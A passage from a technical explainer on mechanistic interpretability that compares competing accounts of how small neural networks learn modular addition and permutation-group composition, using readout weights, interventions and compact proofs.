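| Pizza's logit for the answer 1 | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The midpoints for 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 lie on opposite sides of the centre, so doubling their angles makes them equal. All the midpoints for a given answer lie on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc like slices of a pizza. The logit is small for 10 + 3 because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the clock face, which puts their midpoint close to the centre. For 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 the midpoint is exactly at the centre, so the Pizza cannot distinguish these sums, even though their answers are 0 and 2. When $p$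 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. Using several frequencies also helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

A network can double the angle with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. A pair of neurons can produce an absolute value, because $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For 7 + 6, this approximation gives coordinates of 0.68 and 0.35, whose angle is 27°. The closest answer is still 1, at 30°.

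The Clock and the Pizza both end in the same dot product with $(\cos wc, \sin wc)$. Both therefore predict a readout made of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, so finding such a readout gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The tests that separated them

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary trained attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied, and the other had constant attention, which gives every position the same fixed weight.

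Zhong and colleagues first measured the gradients of the logits with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The two gradients should be the same in the Pizza, where only the average of the embeddings matters, but they generally differ in the Clock. The average cosine similarity between them, called gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with trained attention. The high value is expected, since constant attention passes the sum of the two embeddings to the MLP, and only the direct path around attention treats the two numbers differently. The low value is more informative because it rules out a pure Pizza in the network with trained attention.

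The second measure, distance irrelevance, is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by that logit's standard deviation over all pairs. It would be zero in a perfect Pizza with one frequency, because $a-b$ determines the logit. The measured value was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with trained attention.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the constant-attention network to a single circle and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula's figure is high because both formulas contain the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Even if the logits followed the Pizza formula perfectly, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance.

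None of these tests uses $W_L$ on its own. They need gradients through the whole network, outputs on many inputs, or altered embeddings.

The contrast is also less sharp in complete networks than with a single circle. The full logits of supposed Pizza networks are closer to the Clock's formula. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to additional waves at twice each main frequency, which make up for the weak logits of nearly opposite pairs.

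Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention set at different levels between constant and fully trained. Networks usually learned the Pizza at low settings and the Clock at high ones, and wider networks needed a higher setting to learn the Clock. After several tries, they also found a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that counted as a Pizza on both measures, so the architecture alone is not enough to identify the algorithm.

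### A template that covers both

According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. Their account starts from what they call a simple neuron. Before the cut-off at zero, its value is

$$\cos(wa + \alpha) + \cos(wb + \beta),$$

and its output weights are proportional to $\cos(wc + \alpha + \beta)$. The angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the neuron's input phases, which shift the two waves along.

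They named the algorithm after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows that a number modulo 91 can be recovered from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates in that range, and the two sets share only one number.

A prime modulus cannot be split in this way, but a wave can still narrow the answer approximately. One network from Zhong and colleagues adds modulo 59 with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because $7 \times 17 = 119$ is 1 more than a multiple of 59. If the right answer is 20, this frequency therefore gives 13 and 27 a score of 0.99, against 1 for 20. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of near neighbours an approximate coset. Frequency 3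 gives 13 a score of −0.62, and frequency 44 gives it 0.19. If the frequencies have equal weight, 13 totals 0.56 and the right answer totals 3.

They estimated that with about $\ln n$ randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus of $n$, a network has a roughly even chance of scoring every wrong answer below the right one by at least 15% of the maximum score. For $n = 113$, $\ln n$ is about 4.7, and the network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli from single digits to several thousand.

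McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted sums of waves. In networks without attention, they could do this in every layer and keep 100% accuracy over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, simple neurons described the first MLP layer well, but later layers also needed terms in $a+b$.

The readout weights directly support part of this account, because the frequencies, and therefore the approximate cosets, are visible in $W_L$. But the account is deliberately abstract and does not specify how a group of neurons computes the sum, which is how the Clock and the Pizza differ.

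### The disc and the torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that networks with constant attention and networks with trained attention use the same representation, and that the Clock does not arise in practice. They took all the neurons with the same frequency in a network's first MLP layer, recorded their values before the cut-off at zero for all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs of inputs, and asked what shape these points form.

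For simple neurons, the phases determine the shape the points form. If $\alpha = \beta$ in every neuron, all the values depend on two numbers, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the points fill a disc. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent, the values depend on $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$ separately, and the points lie on a torus. The Clock would put the points on a circle, because it adds the angles before the MLP. Simple neurons cannot produce that circle, so the theorem rules out the Clock only to the extent that real neurons are simple.

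The study therefore relies on measurements. It compared four network designs: one with constant attention, one with trained attention, one that adds the two embeddings before a single MLP, and one that concatenates them. According to its appendix, the researchers trained 703 networks of each design.

- They examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled Pizza and one labelled Clock. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance within the group of neurons they plotted, and the points formed the same disc. In the network with joined embeddings, four directions explained about 25% each, as a torus requires.
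- They estimated each neuron's phases from the pair of inputs that activated it most. The two kinds of attention had very similar distributions of phases, with most neurons close to $\alpha = \beta$. The distance between the distributions was 0.024 according to a figure caption and 0.034 according to an appendix table. Both were far from the network with joined embeddings, at distances of 0.17 and 0.20.
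- They counted the holes in each shape by computer, using 100 networks for each design and depth. A disc has no holes, while a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. Both kinds of attention mostly produced discs in the first layer, and joined embeddings produced tori.

This is strong evidence against the Clock as a description of these networks, particularly because one of them is a network that Zhong and colleagues used as their example of a Clock. But the phase distributions for the two kinds of attention differ by a small but statistically significant amount. Gradient symmetricity still separates the two kinds fairly well, although neither of the older measures does so in every case. Some neurons in the networks with trained attention also respond directly to $a+b$, so attention does a little of the combining before the MLP. The evidence also comes from a single task.

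The remaining contrast is mostly one of degree. Networks with trained attention can have logits that depend less on $a-b$, and their gradients are less symmetric. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think both measures only reflect how much $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ within neurons. Their study does not contradict what Nanda and colleagues found in the readout and in the activations it takes as input, because a disc before the cut-off is compatible with waves in $a+b$ after it.

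### What the output phase leaves open

The choice between a disc and a torus depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, but a neuron's readout column contains only their sum. The following argument is a deduction from the simple-neuron form and not a result reported in these papers. Writing $x = wa$ and $y = wb$,

$$\cos(x+\alpha) + \cos(y+\beta) = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{x+y+\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{x-y+\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big).$$

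Call this value $z$. The neuron's activation is $\text{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$. The first half is one function of $a$ plus another function of $b$, so it has no wave in $a+b$. The second half has one. Applying the series $|\cos t| = \tfrac{2}{\pi} + \tfrac{4}{3\pi}\cos 2t - \ldots$ to the first cosine gives the term

$$\frac{4}{3\pi}\left|\cos\!\Big(\frac{x-y+\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big)\right| \cos(w(a+b)+\alpha+\beta).$$

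Suppose that the neuron's column is $\cos(wc + \gamma)$. Multiplying it by the last cosine gives

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)+\alpha+\beta-\gamma) + \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b+c)+\alpha+\beta+\gamma).$$

The first of these waves peaks at the right answer when $\gamma = \alpha + \beta$. The second shifts from neuron to neuron and cancels across a large group of neurons with varied phases. So the column's output phase should be $\gamma = \alpha + \beta$, and the column need not contain any other information about $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues in the previous section gives the same relation for squared activations.

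For example, two neurons on the 12-hour clock can both have $\gamma = 60°$ when one has $\alpha = \beta = 30°$ and the other has $\alpha = 75°$ and $\beta = -15°$. Their columns are identical, but for the input pair (10, 3), the first neuron's activation is 0.37 and the second's is 1.22.

The same construction works for whole networks. For any list of output phases, we can build two networks with the same $W_L$. In one, every neuron has $\alpha = \beta = \gamma/2$, which produces a disc. In the other, each neuron has a random $\alpha$ and $\beta = \gamma - \alpha$, which produces a torus. Unlike in the general proof of the previous section, the two networks' activations differ, so recording the activations or reading the input weights would distinguish them.

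The logits would distinguish them too. In the disc network, every neuron has the same factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so it remains in the total and gives the Pizza formula. In the torus network, the factor varies with $\alpha-\beta$ and averages out to a constant. The total is then proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the Clock's formula, although nothing in the network added the angles before the MLP. Logits that don't depend on $a-b$ are therefore weak evidence for the Clock. Consistent with this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with joined embeddings, which form tori, have the high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity expected of a Clock.

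### Doubling the angle by numerical integration

Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but they checked the step in between mainly by running inputs through the network. Yip et al. explained that step for networks with constant attention.

These networks average the two embeddings, so each neuron has the same phase $\phi$ for both numbers. Yip and colleagues found that its output phase is almost exactly $2\phi$, as the sum rule requires. Within a group of neurons with the same frequency, the phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving out the factor in $a-b$, the group's contribution to the logit for $c$ is then close to an integral with an exact value:

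$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width. The neurons double the angle only collectively, when their rectangles add up to the area under the curve.

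Yip and colleagues also used the integral to test the explanation. They bounded the approximation error from the phases and widths, without running every pair of inputs, and the bound was tight enough to be informative about the network's behaviour. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. The explanation requires both input and output weights, because $W_L$ contains $2\phi$ but not $\phi$, and values of $\phi$ half a turn apart give the same $2\phi$.

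In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026), He, Wang and colleagues found the same doubled phases in a 512-neuron network that adds modulo 23. They then replaced the ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|z|$, $z^2$ or $z^4$, but fell to about chance level with $z$ (4.1%) and $z^3$ (3.6%). Since $\text{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$ and the linear halves cancel across neurons, any function with a strong symmetric part works.

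This example shows especially clearly what the readout leaves open, because the readout weights are the same in every version. A network that squares the sum of its inputs multiplies them together, because $(p+q)^2$ contains the product $2pq$, while a network that takes absolute values does not. The need for multiplication was one of the main differences between the Clock and the Pizza, but $W_L$ does not show whether a network multiplies.

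The logits give some evidence of the mechanism. He et al. proved that in an idealised version of their network, with squared activations and every frequency present, the logits have a peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the main peak is at 13 and the smaller ones are at 20 and 6. The smaller peaks come from the factor that depends on $a-b$, so a true Clock would not produce them.

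### Square waves, and networks that cannot add

The accounts so far assume that the input weights are smooth waves. Swaroop's *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026) instead reported that most neurons' input weights, as a function of the input number, were nearly square waves. They jumped between a high and a low value, with in-between values only near the jumps. The networks had one layer of 256 ReLU neurons and added modulo 97, with separate input weights for $a$ and $b$.

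The output phases still followed the sum rule in all but a few neurons without a clear frequency. The main wave in a neuron's output weights had a phase of $\phi_a + \phi_b$, where $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are the phases of the main wave in its two sets of input weights. The same was true with most of the other activation functions Swaroop tried. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the phase was often half a turn off, so even the sum rule depends on the activation function.

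Swaroop also built networks by hand, some with cosine input weights and some with square-wave input weights, and gave both kinds cosine output weights with the same phase rule. With 512 neurons, both kinds were right more than 99.9% of the time, so a cosine readout is compatible with either shape of input weights.

Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the training answers replaced by random ones. These networks were right on only 0.40% of new sums, which is worse than guessing. Fewer of their neurons had a clear frequency, but those that did still followed the phase rule almost perfectly. Swaroop then rebuilt each neuron's weights from only its main frequency and phases, using ideal square waves at the input and cosines at the output. The rebuilt networks were right 95.8% of the time.

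Some of the improvement came from the rebuilding itself, which made the waves clean and equal in size. But the frequencies and phases must have come from the trained weights, because the same procedure applied to random weights did no better than chance. The noisy networks had learned most of what they needed for addition, but the rest of their weights interfered with it. Waves with the right phases in a readout are therefore evidence that a network has learned part of a method for modular addition, but we have to run the network to find out whether it can add.

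## Permutation groups: three explanations of the same weights

Adding numbers modulo 113 is one case of combining two elements of a mathematical group. In 2023 and 2024, three teams trained nearly identical small networks to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a few objects, and explained the weights in three different ways. Their descriptions of the readout are compatible, but they disagree mainly about what the neurons compute before it.

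### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

A shelf has five places, numbered 1 to 5, with an object in each. A permutation specifies where the object in each place moves, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them. Composing two permutations means carrying them out in turn, and $xy$ means "first $y$, then $x$". If $y$ moves the object in place 5 to place 2, and $x$ moves the object in place 2 to place 1, then $xy$ moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The order matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, and then those in places 2 and 3, moves the object that started in place 1 to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

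A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, where $(xy)z$ always equals $x(yz)$. One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged. Every element also has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$, and the numbers from 0 to 112 form another under addition modulo 113.

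A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. The 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone form a subgroup of $S_5$, and so do the 60 even permutations, which an even number of swaps can produce. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. The subgroup that leaves place 5 alone has two kinds of coset, with five of each. One kind sorts permutations by where they move 5, and the other sorts them by which place they move to 5. Subgroups that leave different single places alone are conjugate, which means that relabelling the places turns one into another.

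### Representations

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, each of their six permutations is a rotation or reflection of the plane, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. This representation is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split into smaller ones, because no line through the origin stays in place under all six matrices.

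$S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, two of which matter most here. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices to permute five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions, the counterpart of the triangle's three corners in two dimensions.

The character $\chi(x)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for $x$. In the standard representation, it equals the number of positions that $x$ fixes, minus 1. The identity has character 4, and every other permutation has character 2 or less.

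### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations in $S_5$. It learned to compose the remaining pairs as well. Leaving out constant terms, its logit for the answer $z$ is

$$\sum_m u_m(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[l_m(x) + r_m(y)\big],$$

where $l_m$ and $r_m$ are neuron $m$'s input weights for the two permutations. The readout matrix acts directly on the neurons, so it is also the neuron-to-logit map, and $u_m$ is the neuron's column.

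They proposed that the network works as follows, with $\rho(x)$ standing for the matrix that a representation assigns to $x$:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each answer $z$, compute the character of $xyz^{-1}$, which is largest when $z = xy$.

In the standard representation, step 3 gives the number of places that $xy$ and $z$ move to the same destination, minus 1. The cosine method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

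If the account is right, every column of the readout should be a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix $\rho(z)$. Each entry has 120 values, one for each permutation $z$, so the 16 entries of the standard representation span 16 of a column's 120 dimensions, and the sign representation spans one. Chughtai and colleagues sorted the neurons by the representation in their input weights and found 7 sign neurons, 119 standard neurons and 2 that never fired. The sign subspace explained 99.9% of the variance in the map from sign neurons to logits, and the standard subspace explained 93.4% of the variance in the map from standard neurons. Random columns would be expected to give about 1% and 13%.

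They also looked beyond the readout and found that the same two representations accounted for nearly all of the input weights. The two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70%. Removing the part of the activations that corresponds to $\rho(xy)$ in the standard representation raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (4.79). Removing the parts that depend on $\rho(x)$ or $\rho(y)$ alone did not raise the loss. The results were similar across seven groups, in both this network design and a transformer.

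Step 2 is the weak point because ReLU does not multiply numbers. Chughtai and colleagues worked out a way for it to do so, but only for 1 × 1 matrices. In the standard neurons, $\rho(xy)$ accounted for 11.3% of the variance in activations. The separate inputs accounted for 76.7%, and about 12% fitted none of the predicted terms.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the permutations of six objects. They found that a neuron's two inputs, before the cut-off at zero, took only a few distinct values and were almost constant within a coset of some subgroup. More than 99.2% of neurons showed this pattern to some degree. Removing the other neurons left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks on $S_5$.

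The simplest example is a sign neuron, whose cosets are the even and the odd permutations. Its left input is 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one, and its right input has the opposite signs:

| Left permutation | Right permutation | Sum of inputs | Activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |
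| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |

The neuron fires only when the product is odd, but when it is silent the product could be odd or even. A partner neuron with all the input signs reversed fires in the odd cases the first one misses, so together the two separate odd from even products perfectly. Both need the same readout column, which raises the outputs for odd permutations and lowers those for even ones, so the readout cannot show which inputs make each neuron fire.

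Other neurons use pairs of conjugate subgroups. Stander and colleagues describe one such neuron, which tests whether the product $xy$ moves 5 to 1. Places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The left input is the value of the place that $x$ moves to 1, and the right input is minus the value of the place that $y$ moves 5 to. If the two places are the same, then $xy$ moves 5 to 1 and the inputs cancel.

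Suppose $y$ moves 5 to 2, so the right input is −2. If $x$ moves 2 to 1, the left input is 2, the sum is 0 and the neuron is silent. If $x$ leaves 1 in place, the left input is 4 and the neuron fires with an activation of 2. If $x$ moves 4 to 1, the sum is −4 and the neuron is also silent, even though the product does not move 5 to 1. Firing therefore rules out the coset of 24 permutations that move 5 to 1, and the neuron's column lowers their logits relative to the rest. There are 25 such cosets, one for each starting place and destination, and the ones that contain a permutation identify it.

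### Why the same logits and columns fit both accounts

Stander and colleagues showed that counting cosets can produce logits that correlate with characters, so this correlation doesn't by itself show that a network multiplies matrices. For the 25 cosets above, the match is exact. The number of cosets that contain both $xy$ and $z$ is the number of positions that the two permutations move to the same destination, which equals the standard character of $xyz^{-1}$ plus 1.

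The two accounts also overlap inside the network. A permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 1 and column 5 if it moves 5 to 1. Each entry shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset, so the matrix is a complete list of these memberships. The activation of the neuron above, averaged over all pairs of inputs with the same product, is 0 if the product moves 5 to 1 and 2 if it does not. The part of the activation that depends only on the product is therefore a matrix entry, apart from an added constant and a scale factor. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices $\rho(xy)$ from the activations almost perfectly, and this calculation suggests that they would have succeeded with coset neurons too.

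Stander and colleagues also used the readout weights as evidence against the matrix account. The readout columns of neurons that detect the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons that belong to the same class of conjugate subgroups. They concluded that the network treats cosets, not representations, as units.

The high correlation is informative, because arbitrary mixtures of 16 matrix entries would not fall into such tight groups. The correlation near zero is much weaker evidence, because columns from a single representation can easily be uncorrelated. Suppose each column lowers the permutations in one of the 25 cosets. The correlation between columns for two different cosets is then either −0.25 or 0.06, and averages −0.04, even though these 25 columns, once centred, all lie in the standard representation's 16 dimensions.

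They also object that $S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two accounts cannot be the same description under different names. Neurons for one subgroup of ten permutations behaved the same way across networks, even though they used one five-dimensional representation in some and a different one in others.

### Interventions that a different network also passed

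Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing the 128 networks on $S_5$. If the neurons work by cancellation, reversing the sign of one input should ruin the answers, and reversing both should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then respond whenever its inputs fail to cancel. All three predictions were correct.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the identity alone and the whole group, so those networks cannot use cosets. The results moved in the same directions:

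| Change | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Loss on $S_5$ | Accuracy modulo 53 | Loss modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of the right input | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
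| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 0.002 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The networks modulo 53 started with a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time. The results agree because the linear half of ReLU cancels across neurons in both kinds of network, leaving only $|l + r|$, as the previous section explained for modular addition. Reversing both signs leaves this unchanged, while reversing one turns it into $|l - r|$. Any network that relies on the symmetric half of ReLU should respond the same way, whether or not it uses cosets.

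These interventions could have refuted the coset account but did not, so they support it slightly, though not over other accounts that make the same predictions. Stander and colleagues correctly noted that the matrix account does not predict the benefit of the absolute value, but cosets are not the only possible explanation for that benefit.

### Formulas that link the input weights to the columns

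Wu and colleagues fitted matrices to each neuron's input and output weights and looked for relations between them. They found that the representations permute a finite set of vectors, which they call a $\rho$-set. For the standard representation of $S_5$, these are the five corners. Up to scale, a neuron's weights are

$$l(x) = b^T\rho(x)\,a, \qquad r(y) = -a^T\rho(y)\,b', \qquad u(z) = -b^T\rho(z)\,b',$$

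where $b$ and $b'$ are two of the vectors in the set, possibly the same one. There is a neuron for every pair $(b, b')$, and the vector $a$ is the same in all of them. When several neurons share a pair, their combined strength is the same for every pair. The sign neurons follow a simpler pattern of their own.

In the standard representation, let $b$ be corner $j$, let $b'$ be corner $i$, and let $v_k$ be the dot product of $a$ with corner $k$. Then $l(x)$ is $v_k$ for the place $k$ that $x$ moves to $j$, and $r(y)$ is $-v_k$ for the place $k$ that $y$ moves $i$ to. The column $u(z)$ is $-\tfrac45$ if $z$ moves $i$ to $j$, and $\tfrac15$ otherwise. Setting $i = 5$, $j = 1$ and $v = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$ gives the coset neuron described above.

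Adding up all 25 neurons shows how they produce the right answer together. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer, the logit for $z$ is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\big[v_{x^{-1}z(i)} - v_{y(i)}\big].$$

If $z = xy$, then $x^{-1}z = y$, so every term is zero and the logit is zero. For any other $z$, some of the differences are nonzero if the five values are distinct. The differences always add up to zero, so at least one of them is positive and the logit is negative, which means the correct answer always has the largest logit.

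With three objects, one can do the whole calculation by hand. Let $v = (1, 0, -1)$ and let both inputs be the identity, so the right answer is also the identity:

| Answer $z$ | Logit | Character of $xyz^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| identity | 0 | 2 |
| swap 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 |
| swap 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 |
| swap 1 and 3 | −2 | 0 |
| move every object one place along | −2 | −1 |
| move every object one place back | −2 | −1 |

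The logits and characters have a correlation of 0.89, although the calculation never multiplied two matrices. However, the three swaps have the same character but not the same logit. Any other pair of inputs gives the same six logits in a different order, because the logit depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance.

This shows what the earlier accounts left open. The matrix account did not explain how ReLU neurons produce $\rho(xy)$, or which mixture of matrix entries each neuron uses. The coset account explained when a neuron's inputs cancel. But many sets of values cancel on the right coset, and the account did not specify which values the network needs or how they should relate across neurons. It also required only that a column be lower on its coset than elsewhere, and it omitted the constant terms added to the logits.

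The formulas also explain a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ far more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, so a complete set of neurons needs $5^2 = 25$. The smallest $\rho$-set for the other has 10 vectors, so a complete set of neurons needs 100. The six-dimensional representation would need 400, more than the 128 neurons available, and none of 50 networks learned it.

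### Proofs of accuracy as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues judged each explanation by whether it could help prove that a network is accurate. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs always establishes its accuracy, but requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should give a valid guarantee that takes less computation, which Wu and colleagues call a compact proof.

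The proof for the $\rho$-set account has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly.
2. Compute the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Bi-equivariance makes the margin the same for every pair, so a single run is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
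4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this bound. The real network must be right on all of them.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a poor explanation makes the idealised network differ more from the real one, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. The time needed for a proof grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for checking every pair. A proof took 0.75 seconds on average and a full check took 2.2. The 0.75 seconds does not include finding the explanation, which involved a fragile clustering step that the researchers ran several times for each network.

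Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average, but the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half. They inspected the networks and found that the formulas did not fit 45 of the 100. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others many of the pairs $(b, b')$ were missing. The mean guarantee for the other 55 networks was 91.7%.

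The account fitted some groups less well, failing for 48 of 100 networks trained on the permutations of four objects and for 78 of 100 trained on the even permutations of five. Missing pairs were much more common in both cases than in $S_5$. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs, much as networks that do modular addition approximate an integral.

A similar proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. This does not refute the account, since all the networks Wu and colleagues examined had nearly constant values on cosets. To turn the account into a proof, they had to assume the worst about everything it leaves unspecified, and they acknowledge some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A guarantee of zero may therefore only mean that the explanation is incomplete or the proof is crude, although a high guarantee is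 strong evidence for an explanation.

### What the columns could and could not settle

The figures of 99.9% and 93.4% remain correct under all three accounts. The columns consist of entries from the sign and standard representations, and a network that had computed $\rho(xy)$ could use them to find the right answer. The readout evidence was not misleading about the last step, but it did not establish the step before, because the same columns also suit neurons that detect cosets. Chughtai and colleagues used evidence from activations too, which showed that $\rho(xy)$ was present but did not show how it arose.

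They could also have learned more from the columns. A 16-dimensional subspace allows any mixture of matrix entries, whereas $-b^T\rho(z)b'$ is a particular kind of mixture. Fitting that form to a column reveals $b$ and $b'$ up to scale, and therefore the coset the neuron detects. Fitting it to all the columns shows whether any pairs are missing, which was one of the two ways the formulas failed.

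The other failure is invisible in the readout, because $a$ does not appear in $u(z)$. The readout matrix alone therefore cannot distinguish networks that fail this way from the ones that Wu and colleagues understood. If each neuron in the 25 columns of the standard representation has its own values $v$ instead of a shared set, the readout matrix stays the same and the right answer still has the highest logit. But a wrong answer may tie with it for some inputs, because the argument that at least one difference is positive holds only if all the neurons have the same values. The networks in which $a$ varied tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

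### A theory of what training produces

In June 2026, largely the same team that had found doubled phases in modular addition published a theory for all finite groups. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied networks with one hidden layer and squared activations, trained on every pair of inputs. When a neuron's weights involve a single representation, one can write them as

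$$l(x) = \text{tr}(\rho(x)A), \qquad r(y) = \text{tr}(\rho(y)B), \qquad u(z) = \text{tr}(\rho(z)C),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. They proved that, from random starting weights, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different) with probability 1. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ all become rank one, which means that each is the product of a column vector and a row vector, and $C$ becomes a positive multiple of $BA$.

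Wu and colleagues had already observed this structure in trained ReLU networks, although He and colleagues describe it as new. The theorem explains why it appears and permits a limited inference from the readout to the input weights. In the notation of the $\rho$-set formulas, $A$ is proportional to $ab^T$ and $B$ to $b'a^T$, so their product is proportional to $b'b^T$. A readout column therefore shows one vector from each input matrix, $b$ and $b'$, but not $a$. Similarly, the readout in modular addition doesn't show the two separate input phases.

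The proof covers an idealised form of training in which each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights keep a fixed length, the outputs stay small, and a simplified loss replaces the usual one. He et al. show that this simplified training stays close to the real one over any fixed period if the outputs are small enough, but the theorem describes long-run behaviour, which that result does not cover.

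The theorem also describes only individual neurons. He and colleagues prove that the neurons together give the right answer for groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition modulo an odd number. For groups in which order matters, they assume this and check it in experiments, including one on a group of 21 elements. The theorem does not restrict $b$ to a finite set of corners or make $a$ the same for all neurons, so it does not predict the coset neurons found in ReLU networks.

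It also doesn't determine which representations a network will learn. In wide networks with squared activations, He and colleagues found that larger representations were learned more often, because random starting weights contain more of them. In the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues, the largest representation never appeared.

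## Applying the readout to earlier layers

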